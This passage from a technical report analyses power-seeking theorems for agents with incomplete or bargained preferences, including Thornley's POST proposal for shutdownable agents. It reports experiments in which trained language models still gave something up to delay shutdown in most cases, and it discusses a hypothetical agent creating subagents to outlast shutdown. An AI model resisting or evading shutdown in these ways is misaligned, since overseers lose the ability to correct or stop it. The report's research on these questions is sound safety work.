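Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley replied that it can treat an uncertain sequence of trades as a lottery. Suppose an agent has mushroom, and accepting anchovy would give it a 50 per cent chance of a later offer of pepperoni. The agent then compares mushroom with a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. It may have no preference between the two, in which case keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake by its own standards. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent stuck with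 mushroom would regret not having become the sort of agent that gets pepperoni. The dispute is about whether an agent must prefer a gamble that sometimes gives it something better than what it has and otherwise gives it something it can't compare with what it has.

Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer or a training process could complete a myopic agent's preferences in advance, so that it accepts the right trades. Wentworth and Lorell also mention this possibility. But Thornley shows that completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and is equally likely to face either of two situations. In the first, choosing B leads to an improved version of A, so choosing A is a mistake. In the second, choosing A leads to an improved version of B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake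 is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which equals 0.5 for any p. Fixing the agent's preference in advance therefore doesn't help unless the designer knows which situation is more likely.

Other commenters doubted that the members would always sign a contract. One pointed out that making contracts takes resources, and that rational parties with private information sometimes fail to complete mutually beneficial trades. Another raised the problem of irreversible steps. The members can pass through anchovy to reach pepperoni, but death leaves them no further moves. This applies directly to Pac-Man, whose members can only make a deal before the ghost reaches him.

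Thornley's reply defends incomplete preferences but drops the special protection that the veto gave the current outcome. Under his alternative rule, an agent compares whole sequences of trades, discards any that another beats, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If Pac-Man followed this rule with the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5), and chose at random among the three endings, he would reach a fruit with probability ⅔ in every deal, even if he had been drifting towards the ghost.

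## What happens when preferences are incomplete?

Under Thornley's rule, Pac-Man's two-thirds chance of a fruit comes entirely from choosing at random. His members don't agree on the ranking of any two endings, so his preferences leave the choice open, while the power-seeking theorems are about what an agent chooses. With incomplete preferences, whether an agent tends towards the larger set therefore depends on how it picks among the options its preferences leave open, and on which incomplete preferences it is allowed to have. Unless credited otherwise, the derivations and counts below are new to this report.

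### A gap is not a tie

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a bruised cherry is worth (8, 3) to Pac-Man's two members, a fresh cherry (8, 4) and an apple (4, 5). Pac-Man has no preference between the apple and the bruised cherry, because each is better for one member. If he were indifferent between them, he would prefer the fresh cherry to the apple, because he prefers the fresh cherry to the bruised one. But he has no preference between the apple and the fresh cherry either, so his preferences are incomplete.

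Theorists usually represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers lottery A to lottery B if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set and higher under at least one. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can respect all the agent's preferences, but it doesn't show which pairs of lotteries the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can show this too. Their theorem requires preferences to be transitive and continuous and to satisfy the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a theory that covers beliefs as well as values, and also represents preferences with a convex set of expected utilities.

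"Convex" here means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding such an average never changes the preferences, because if two functions both rank one lottery above another, so does their average. The preferences therefore don't determine how many members the agent has. A rule such as the random dictator, which draws a member by lot, needs more information than the preferences contain. But a rule that only picks out maximal options can be applied using the preferences alone, so we can treat the preference relation itself as the parameter and permute it.

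### Picking among maximal options

With the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5), all three of Pac-Man's certain endings are maximal in every deal, because he prefers none of them to any other. The table shows the results of applying four tests or rules to this case.

| Test or rule | B ahead | Tie | A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the set contain a maximal ending? | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Pick uniformly among maximal endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
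| Pick uniformly among maximal lotteries | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick the first maximal ending on a list headed by the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The test in the top row checks only what is permissible. Turner and Tadepalli use the same kind of test for a single utility function, scoring a set 1 if it contains an optimal lottery and 0 if it doesn't. Their Lemma B.9 also covers the version with maximal options, because relabelling everything preserves maximality and enlarging a set doesn't remove the maximal options it contains. But if all the endings are incomparable, A and B both score 1 in every deal, and the theorem's inequality holds only because both counts are zero.

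The test is more informative when fewer options are maximal. Suppose there are n outcomes, the ghost is the only one in A, and m of the n cards are maximal, where m is at least 2. Then B is ahead in n − m of every n deals, and the rest are ties. When members rank 1,000 outcomes independently, few cards are maximal for a committee of two but most are for a committee of ten, so we learn little from the test about the larger committee.

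Picking uniformly among maximal endings is a neutral rule, so the extension to profiles applies. Pac-Man does better under this rule than the theorem guarantees, because he reaches a fruit with probability ⅔ in all six deals, rather than with certainty in only four. His chance of dying, averaged over the deals, is still ⅓, as it is under every neutral rule that always picks one of the endings.

The count changes again if lotteries are allowed. An even chance of (20, 1) and (4, 5) is worth (12, 3), which is better than (8, 3), so the maximal lotteries are the mixtures of the two outer cards. An agent that picks uniformly among these gives each outer card an average probability of one half, so B is ahead only in the two deals where the ghost has the middle card.

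### Counting ghosts

The figure of ⅔ depends on treating death as one outcome, and splitting death into several outcomes changes the figure without changing the game or Pac-Man's values. The arcade game has four ghosts. If we list death by the red ghost separately from death by any of the others, there are four endings instead of three, and Pac-Man dies half the time under a uniform pick. If we list all four ghosts separately, he dies two thirds of the time.

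Any count over permutations depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, because the division determines which permutations exist. For an ordinary maximizer with a given utility function, splitting an outcome into equally good versions changes the count but not what the agent does. It dies if death is best and survives otherwise, no matter how many ghosts we list as separate ways to die. But an agent that picks uniformly among maximal endings behaves differently once we split an outcome, even if its preferences stay the same.

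One fix is to choose among the distinct cards first, then among the outcomes with the chosen card. Four equally good deaths then count once. This rule is still neutral, because it groups outcomes by their value to the members rather than by name. But it doesn't help with near-duplicates. If one member slightly prefers the red ghost and the other slightly prefers the pink one, the two endings are incomparable, and the rule counts both.

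The bottom row of the table shows a familiar failure of tie-breaks that depend on an option's label. An agent that chooses the ghost whenever the ghost is maximal behaves exactly like the committee whose status quo is the ghost. The list used to break ties could come from the order in which a search procedure generates options, or the order in which someone writes them in a question, without any deliberate bias towards death.

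### Rules with a memory

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that leaves it with something worse than it started with. If Pac-Man has no preference between the apple and either cherry, he may swap the fresh cherry for the apple and then the apple for the bruised cherry, even though he prefers the fresh cherry to the bruised one.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid strictly dominated strategies, and presents theorems against Wentworth and Lorell's claim that they cannot. A simple rule along these lines is never to accept anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Pac-Man would then refuse the bruised cherry after giving up the fresh one.

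A rule that depends on past offers can still be neutral, because relabelling those offers along with the menu and the preferences relabels the agent's choice in the same way. But we can use Lemma B.10 with the past held fixed only if the swaps leave the past unchanged. A strawberry that Pac-Man turned down earlier and can no longer have meets this condition, because swapping the ghost with the cherry or the apple doesn't affect it. An earlier offer that is still on the menu has no effect, because a maximal option is never worse than anything on the menu.

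The proof no longer guarantees the inequality if the options an agent has turned down include lotteries. Suppose Pac-Man picks uniformly among the permitted endings and once turned down an even chance of the ghost and the cherry. In two of the six deals, the ghost and cherry have the outer cards, so the lottery he refused was worth (12, 3). The rule then forbids the apple, which is worth (8, 3), and leaves him equally likely to die or to get the cherry. B is now ahead in only four deals and ties in two, and his average chance of dying rises from 33 to 39 per cent. The inequality still holds in this example.

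Having no plan can be much worse. Suppose Pac-Man passes ten ghosts before he reaches the cherry and the apple. At each ghost he can turn towards it and die, or keep going, and death by any ghost counts as the same ending. When the ghost is dealt one of the outer cards, he has no preference between dying and going on. If he tosses a coin at each junction, he dies with probability 1,023/1,024. When the ghost is dealt the middle card, he prefers an even chance of the two fruits to dying, so he always keeps going. A is therefore ahead in four deals and B in two, the reverse of the usual result. The proof fails because death is available at ten junctions and the fruits only at the end, so swapping the ghost with the cherry changes the game.

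If Pac-Man instead picks one of the three endings at random before he sets out, and sticks to it, he reaches a fruit with probability ⅔ in every deal. But if he picked uniformly among the game's twelve routes, he would die with probability ⅚, because ten of them are fatal.

Commenters on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* debated whether avoiding bad trades gradually forces an agent to behave as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences, an effect called "trammelling". One raised a related objection to Petersen's proposal, complaining that it merely "frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens before the first step. That may be a fair complaint if the goal is to make the gaps last, but deciding early helps the power-seeking proof because there is no history yet for the swaps to disturb.

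### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Thornley (2025) proposes a particular kind of incomplete preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, first posted in May 2025 and revised in July 2026. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley hopes that such an agent will do useful work without resisting shutdown.

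"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST agent that knows exactly what each action leads to picks a trajectory length at random, then takes the best trajectory of that length.

A two-member committee can represent these preferences. Both members rank trajectories of the same length identically, but one adds a large bonus for every extra timestep and the other subtracts it. If the bonus is large enough, they never agree about two trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad those are otherwise. POST differs here from Pac-Man's preferences about fruit, where a big enough improvement to the cherry would make both members prefer it.

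Now suppose that death by the ghost is a short trajectory, that the two fruits are long trajectories of equal length, and that Pac-Man prefers the cherry to the apple. Swapping the ghost and the cherry gives an agent that prefers the ghost to the apple. Swapping the ghost and the apple gives one that prefers the cherry to the ghost. POST forbids both preferences because each is between trajectories of different lengths. Both swaps therefore violate the second condition of retargetability, that the permuted parameter must be allowed.

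Pac-Man's preference has six permuted versions, and POST allows only two of them: preferring the cherry to the apple, and the reverse. If he chooses the length with a fair coin, he dies half the time under both. With 999 fruits he would still die half the time, because he chooses the length before looking for the best fruit. Without POST, an agent that picked uniformly among maximal endings would favour the fruits over dying in 998 of every 1,000 permutations and tie in the other two.

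*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes complete preferences as a condition common to the theorems about shutdown, including Turner and Tadepalli's, and POST as a way to avoid those theorems. Completeness matters to Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13, which gives the agent a single utility function. But their Theorem 3.6 and Lemma B.9 assume nothing about preferences and cover agents that pick uniformly among incomparable options. POST avoids their proof because it restricts which incomplete preferences an agent can have.

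A swap between lengths stays within POST if it exchanges all the trajectories of one length with all those of another, which requires equally many of each. Equal numbers will be rare. In a game with two moves at every step, for instance, the number of trajectories doubles with each extra step.

An agent can also satisfy POST and still usually survive past the earliest shutdown time. If there are ten possible trajectory lengths and the agent gives each the same probability, it outlasts the shortest one nine times in ten, whatever its other preferences. This is the same problem as counting ghosts, with timesteps in place of ghosts. Thornley hopes the agent won't give up anything to change these odds, but the odds themselves can still favour a longer life.

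### What the restriction leaves in place

Preferences that satisfy POST still satisfy it after swaps between trajectories of the same length. Suppose there are 1,000 long trajectories of the same length, and Pac-Man stays in his corner in one and takes over the rest of the maze in the other 999. POST allows any ranking of these trajectories. So if an agent lives that long and picks its top-ranked trajectory, with no ties, it will take over the maze under 999 times as many permutations of the ranking as it will stay in the corner.

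*Towards Shutdownable Agents* accounts for this by presenting POST as a failsafe for agents whose preferences between same-length trajectories have turned out badly. In the comments on the paper, someone asked whether a POST agent might create subagents to carry on its work after it is shut down. The reply concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out, and that the agent would do it if it looked like a good enough move for each possible trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would also satisfy POST, and that the agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide them, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

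Real-world agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, an agent compares two lotteries with the same possible trajectory lengths by finding each lottery's expected utility given each length and adding these up. It chooses the lottery with the higher sum, ignoring how likely each length is.

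In a test question from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an AI system has to write a case brief. There is a 65 per cent chance that it will be shut down early and the brief will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance that it will be shut down late and the brief will score 9. The system can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximizer writes it. An agent that follows Neutrality+ goes by the unweighted sum of the two scores, which the script lowers from 12 to 8, so it doesn't write it.

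Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, which says you shouldn't pay because you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise does its best given each length but ignores that it could live longer. In his example, an agent has two timesteps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more timesteps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a POST agent presses it only half the time. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the number of coins beyond the button increases.

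Those coins also give an ordinary agent its reason to delay shutdown, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The loss is small when the agent can collect nearly as much in a short life as in a long one. Finding out how much it matters in practice would take experiments outside gridworlds.

### Training for POST

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less if it keeps choosing the same length. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

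λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer life. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first round's length in round two multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that can't remember what it did last time does best by tossing a fair coin. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

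Their very simple agents learned to do both. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on gridworlds the networks had not seen. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it is certain to choose one of them. The trained agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for agents with an ordinary reward. They also collected about 74 per cent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the agents with an ordinary reward.

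The April 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gave a neutrality score of 0.96 for language models. A later version added questions like the one about the case brief, and reported that training cut the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for another. An update on 7 October 2026 disclosed that the order of the options had caused part of these effects. This is an example of the label-based tie-break. If a model always picks the option listed first, shuffling the list makes its choices look random.

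Cullen and colleagues reran the experiments on four larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. In the table of new results, "ordinary" models are those given the same training but with a conventional reward, and low-gain questions are those where influencing shutdown raises the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Neutrality score after POST training | Pays to influence shutdown: ordinary | After POST training | Low-gain questions: ordinary | After POST training |
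|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The neutrality scores are high, since a perfectly even chooser would average only about 0.90 with eight answers per question. Almost all of the randomness remained when the order of the options stayed the same, so shuffling does not explain the new scores. The training also seems to do more than add noise. Noise would push the rate at which models accept a loss to influence shutdown towards 50 per cent, but Qwen3-14B fell below 50 per cent on the low-gain questions. All four models still influenced shutdown in at least 94 per cent of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both lengths.

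But on the main test, every model still gave something up to delay shutdown at least about two thirds of the time. The training taught them to choose fairly evenly between certain trajectories of different lengths, but this only partly carried over to lotteries. Thornley's proof requires further conditions to get from choices between trajectories to choices between lotteries, and these models evidently don't meet all of them reliably.

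## Does reaching more outcomes count as gaining power when goals are bargained over?

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem shows a tendency towards larger sets of outcomes. Calling this power-seeking assumes that an agent that can reach more outcomes is better able to achieve its goals. That assumption is safe for an agent with one utility function, because it can ignore any option it doesn't want. In a composite agent, extra options can leave one member worse off, or even all of them if they reopen their bargain after each event. The calculations for agents with several members are this report's own unless credited otherwise.

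### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, an agent's success at one goal is its optimal value V*, the most reward it can expect from its current state s under the reward function R. Averaging V* over a probability distribution of reward functions gives a rough measure of power, to which they make two corrections. They subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, because it has no control over that, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite for very patient agents:

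POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average.

Suppose every state's reward comes independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A dead end has power ½, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws. If Pac-Man can choose among 999 fruits, his power is 0.999. Power also depends on what the options are, not just how many there are. If a very patient agent can stay where it is or alternate with a neighbouring state, its power is only about 0.58, because it can spend at most half its time in the neighbouring state.

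Extra options never lower the optimal value for any goal, because the old best plan is still available, so they can't lower the average across goals either.

The measure depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution values only the ghost, death gives Pac-Man the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations of the whole distribution. If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has more power than the second under at least as many permutations as the reverse.

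Even so, the option that gives more power isn't always better under most goals. In the earlier menu, Pac-Man could choose certain death or one of two 30–70 gambles between the fruits, and death was the best choice under four of the six permutations of the utilities 10, 9 and 0. But averaged over all six, death is worth about 6.3 and the better gamble for each permutation about 7.7, so the gambles give him more power. Turner and colleagues describe a similar environment, where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They explain that power depends on the mean optimal value, whereas the count of goals behaves more like a median.

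### What the members gain

For an agent that maximizes a Nash product, the natural substitute for the optimal value is the largest product it can attain. If the disagreement numbers are fixed, adding an option can't lower this maximum. If B contains a copy of A, the largest product attainable in B, averaged over a joint orbit, is at least as large as the same average for A. So by the agent's own measure, being able to reach more outcomes still counts as having more power.

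A group that can reach more outcomes may not seem more powerful to all its members. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a rival to Nash's rule, and the reading notes *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) give the paper's example of what was wrong with Nash's rule. Disagreement is worth (0, 0). The original set of attainable utilities has corners at (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). The set then grows to have corners at (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any utility the first member gets, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.7), so the second member's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

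Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence condition with a monotonicity condition. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) states that under this condition, neither party should lose if the set of feasible outcomes expands without changing the most each party could get separately. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule meets the condition by giving each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

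A party can still lose under their rule if the expansion raises the other party's maximum. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that the egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the largest equal gain, satisfies the stronger condition that no expansion makes anyone worse off. In the table, options are added one at a time to the original set, and lotteries are allowed.

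| Rule | Original set | After adding (1, 0.7) | After adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (1.09, 0.55) |
| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Sum of utilities | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) | (2, 0) |

Only the egalitarian rule protects the second member in both cases. Unlike Nash's rule, it requires someone to decide how many units of one member's utility equal one unit of the other's.

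These losses don't necessarily average out over permutations. Suppose Pac-Man's three endings have the cards (10, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4), in any order, with disagreement at (0, 0). If he can reach only the ghost, the second member gets 2, 3 or 4 equally often, for an average of 3. If he can reach all three endings, the Nash product always selects the card (10, 2), even when lotteries are allowed, so the second member always gets 2. If the 2021 idea of power is applied to that member alone, it has more power when Pac-Man can reach only the ghost than when he can reach every ending. The first member's average rises from about 3.3 to 10. The second member's loss comes from how the two members' goals conflict, since it averages 3 in both cases if each member's utilities are shuffled separately.

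Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes a similar point about separate agents. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza, so power isn't always something people have at one another's expense. But if they want different toppings and won't defer, one of them can be sure of getting a topping only if the others can't prevent it. The members of a composite agent are in the same position, and giving the agent more options doesn't determine which of them benefits.

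Even the agent's own measure can fall if a new option changes the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that an agreement requires everyone's consent, but any one party can force disagreement. Suppose we add an option worth (0.7, 0) to the original set, and the first member can take it alone. Both members prefer (0.75, 0.75), but the first member now gets 0.7 if talks fail. The Nash bargain moves to (0.85, 0.45), and the product of the gains falls from 0.5625 to 0.0675. Even measured from the old disagreement point, the product falls to about 0.38.

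### Would the agent take the larger set?

Suppose an agent has the original set and can move to the one with (1, 0.7) without penalty. If it simply maximizes the Nash product, it moves, because the highest product it can reach rises from 0.5625 to 0.70.

A committee that must agree unanimously and expects to bargain again after the move will reject the move, because the second member foresees a drop from 0.75 to 0.70 and vetoes it. If someone had already added the new option, that member would give up as much as 0.05 to have it destroyed. A single maximizer would never give up anything to lose an option, provided it expects to keep the same goal and choose well later.

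The first member can offer to compensate the second. On the edge of the larger set, any point that gives the first member between 0.75 and about 0.83 leaves neither worse off than before. For example, both would vote to move if they first agreed on a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of (1, 0.7) and a 20 per cent chance of (0, 1), which is worth 0.8 to the first member and 0.76 to the second.

However, the agreement has to hold after the move. Once the members have the larger set, their lottery has a Nash product of 0.608, compared with 0.70 for (1, 0.7). Applying Nash's rule again, with disagreement at (0, 0), would therefore cancel the compensation. If the second member expects this, they will still veto the move.

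Kıbrıs says a bargaining rule can be read as an arbitrator's recommendation or as a prediction of what negotiators will do. An arbitrator who can impose the Nash bargain will always accept the larger set of outcomes. Negotiators may need a contract they can't reopen before they accept it.

### Tossing the coin again

Timing matters even without a veto. Suppose two members want the same indivisible prize, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving the prize to either member yields a Nash product of 0. Tossing a fair coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the agent tosses the coin.

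Suppose the first member has won the toss. If the agent applies the same rule to its next choice, handing over the prize scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.25, so it tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so neither member ever gets the prize. Adding a constant c to all the utilities doesn't help, because handing over the prize then scores (1 + c) × c and tossing again scores (½ + c)², which is always 0.25 higher.

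This agent keeps its options open indefinitely, as a power-seeker might, but neither of its members benefits.

The same behaviour can make an extra option harmful by the agent's own measure. Suppose that after the first toss only one more is possible, and it lowers each member's utility by 0.1. The agent will toss again, because the second toss gives each member an expected utility of 0.4, for a Nash product of 0.16, while handing over the prize still gives a product of 0. Each member therefore expects 0.4 from the start, rather than the 0.5 they would expect without the second toss. The extra option lowers the Nash product from 0.25 to 0.16, and an agent that foresaw this would try to remove it.

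The problem disappears if the agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. The plan "toss once and honour the result" scores 0.25, and a second coin can't change that. With commitment, a sequence of choices becomes a single menu of lotteries, one for each plan. Enlarging the menu then can't lower the best attainable product, and the extension to profiles applies under its usual conditions.

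Free information raises the same difficulty. Tarsney relates his results to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. But suppose the two members have only one coin, which has already landed under a cup. Before looking, they can agree that heads gives the prize to the first member and tails gives it to the second. If they look first, the one who would lose has no reason to agree, and they can no longer use the coin to share the prize fairly.

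In a discussion of Garrabrant's posts on geometric rationality, one commenter described this kind of conflict in a merger between two AI systems. One wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Another commenter suggested that they toss a coin they both trust, then build a successor with only the winner's goal. This commits them to the result, because the successor would have no reason to toss again. The successor also has a single utility function, so extra options can't hurt it.

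### Garrabrant's case against independence

Garrabrant argues that a fair-minded agent should reject the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

His counterexample is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California, where he would like to live far more than in either city and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80 per cent chance of an offer and agree to move there if he gets one. Since Bob already stands to gain so much from this plan, they decide that Atlanta is the fair choice if he doesn't get an offer.

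Garrabrant gives no utilities, but it is easy to find some that fit. Let California be worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

The product ranks Boston above Atlanta, but reverses the order when both plans include the same chance of California.

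Garrabrant argues that if the couple chose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback and then learned that there is no job, they would refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston. This answers the objection that someone could exploit them, since they prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options and so should be willing to pay. In his account, they keep to the plan that was fair before they heard the news, and Bob accepts Atlanta because of how well he would have done had the job come through. Garrabrant also suggests that even if they had never discussed a fallback, they might follow the plan they would have made.

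His reply is consistent, but it relies on the commitment that was missing from the coin example. If the couple reopened the question after losing the job, they would pay the penny, just as the coin-tossing agent pays for another toss.

Some commenters doubted that the couple's choice is as fair as it looks. One pointed out that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that both would be better off with an insurance contract under which they could move there and Bob could compensate Alice. Garrabrant answered that he had chosen a large decision so that adequate compensation wouldn't be possible. He agreed that the couple should maximize the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate. But he was describing the couple's preferences, and he asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't.

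Another commenter proposed a single utility function that also depends on whether Bob got the offer. Living in Atlanta after the offer falls through would then be a different outcome from living there after getting it, and the couple wouldn't violate the axiom. This works for any one case, and Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 would then cover the couple. But the function would have to change with the odds. With the utilities in the table, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California was greater than one in nine, so at 10 per cent the couple would fall back on Boston.

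One commenter answers Garrabrant's question about the couple's preferences with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The commenter takes the theorem to mean that a group's choices can count as rational preferences only if they maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and so concludes that Garrabrant is describing a mechanism for making decisions rather than preferences. In the original post, Garrabrant argues that even one person can reasonably divide good fortune among their various desires, as the couple do between themselves.

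This dispute over what to call the rule affects what counts as power. If the couple's ranking is a real preference, they have more power when they can reach a plan with a higher product. If it is only a procedure for settling disagreements, only Alice and Bob as individuals have goals, and a higher product may leave one of them worse off.

### Can power rank every pair of options?

Tarsney asks how far the idea of power as a convergent goal holds without a Markov decision process. His agent has one utility function and moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws the utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions: permuting the outcomes never changes the probabilities, no range of utility functions has probability zero,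 and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

He then compares positions in four ways. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if it chooses the more powerful one with probability 1.

| A position gives more power if its set of lotteries | Convergence |
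|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | Strict |
| Contains the other set in its interior, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | Weak only |
| Contains a relabelled copy in its interior | Strict |

Survival usually meets the condition in the top row and often the one below it. An agent that stays alive can normally produce the same lottery as if it had died, by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Tarsney acknowledges that this is somewhat idealized, and that real choices rarely add to an agent's options without removing others.

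An agent that maximizes a Nash product with fixed disagreement numbers, and sticks to its plan, never does worse when options are added to its set. But it may have no use for the added options that make convergence absolute in the second row. Suppose Pac-Man has three equally weighted members, each of whom values a different ending at 1 and the others at 0. The product is highest when each ending has probability ⅓. If he can already produce that lottery and small variations on it, he gains nothing from being able to bring about any ending with certainty. The same is true if the utilities change slightly.

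This matters for the case Tarsney considers most predictive, in which an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximizer can't do better than absolute power and may give up a lot or take large risks to get it, whereas the three-member Pac-Man would give up nothing for it.

Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of positions and be a convergent goal for every distribution that meets his conditions. With three outcomes, his proof uses a choice between two devices, a shield and a magnet. The shield lets Pac-Man rule out one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. The magnet lets him raise the probability of one outcome to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others.

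If Pac-Man values two endings at 1 and the third at 0, he prefers the shield, which gives him an expected utility of 1, to the magnet, which gives him 0.8. If he values only one ending at 1 and the others at 0, he prefers the magnet, which gives him 0.6, to the shield, which gives him 0.5. A probability distribution can treat all three endings alike and still make either case more likely, so being equally unsure about each ending isn't enough to predict his choice.

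The 2021 measure ranks the two devices once we specify a distribution. With independent uniform utilities, the shield is worth 0.625 on average and the magnet 0.6, and two thirds of agents would choose the shield. Tarsney's result means that other distributions reverse the order.

Bargaining can also reverse it. Suppose one of Pac-Man's members values only the cherry and the other values only the apple. Either member alone would choose the magnet and use it on its favourite fruit. Together, with disagreement at (0, 0), they do better with the shield, which lets them rule out the ghost and have an even chance of each fruit. Each member's expected utility is then 0.5, and the product of their expected utilities is 0.25. With the magnet, the best they can do is toss a coin to decide which fruit to favour, which gives each member an expected utility of 0.4 and reduces the product to 0.16. So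 even if every member would choose the magnet for itself, we can't infer that the agent would choose it.

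## What does this say about trained AI systems?

Developers choose a reward rather than writing a system's goals directly, and the goals that training produces may differ from that reward and from one another. The power-seeking theorems can still apply, because the reward can be the parameter that is permuted. A system that works internally like a coalition can favour the larger set of outcomes as strongly as a simple maximizer does, provided changing the reward changes all of its goals together. If some goals stay the same whatever the reward, the tendency can weaken or disappear. The calculations for agents with several goals are again this report's own.

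### What the reward changes

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Given a parameter θ, such as a reward function, the process produces each possible policy with some probability, and each policy leads to certain trajectories. So θ fixes the probabilities of ending up in A and in B. The theorem uses only these probabilities, so it doesn't matter how the policy works internally.

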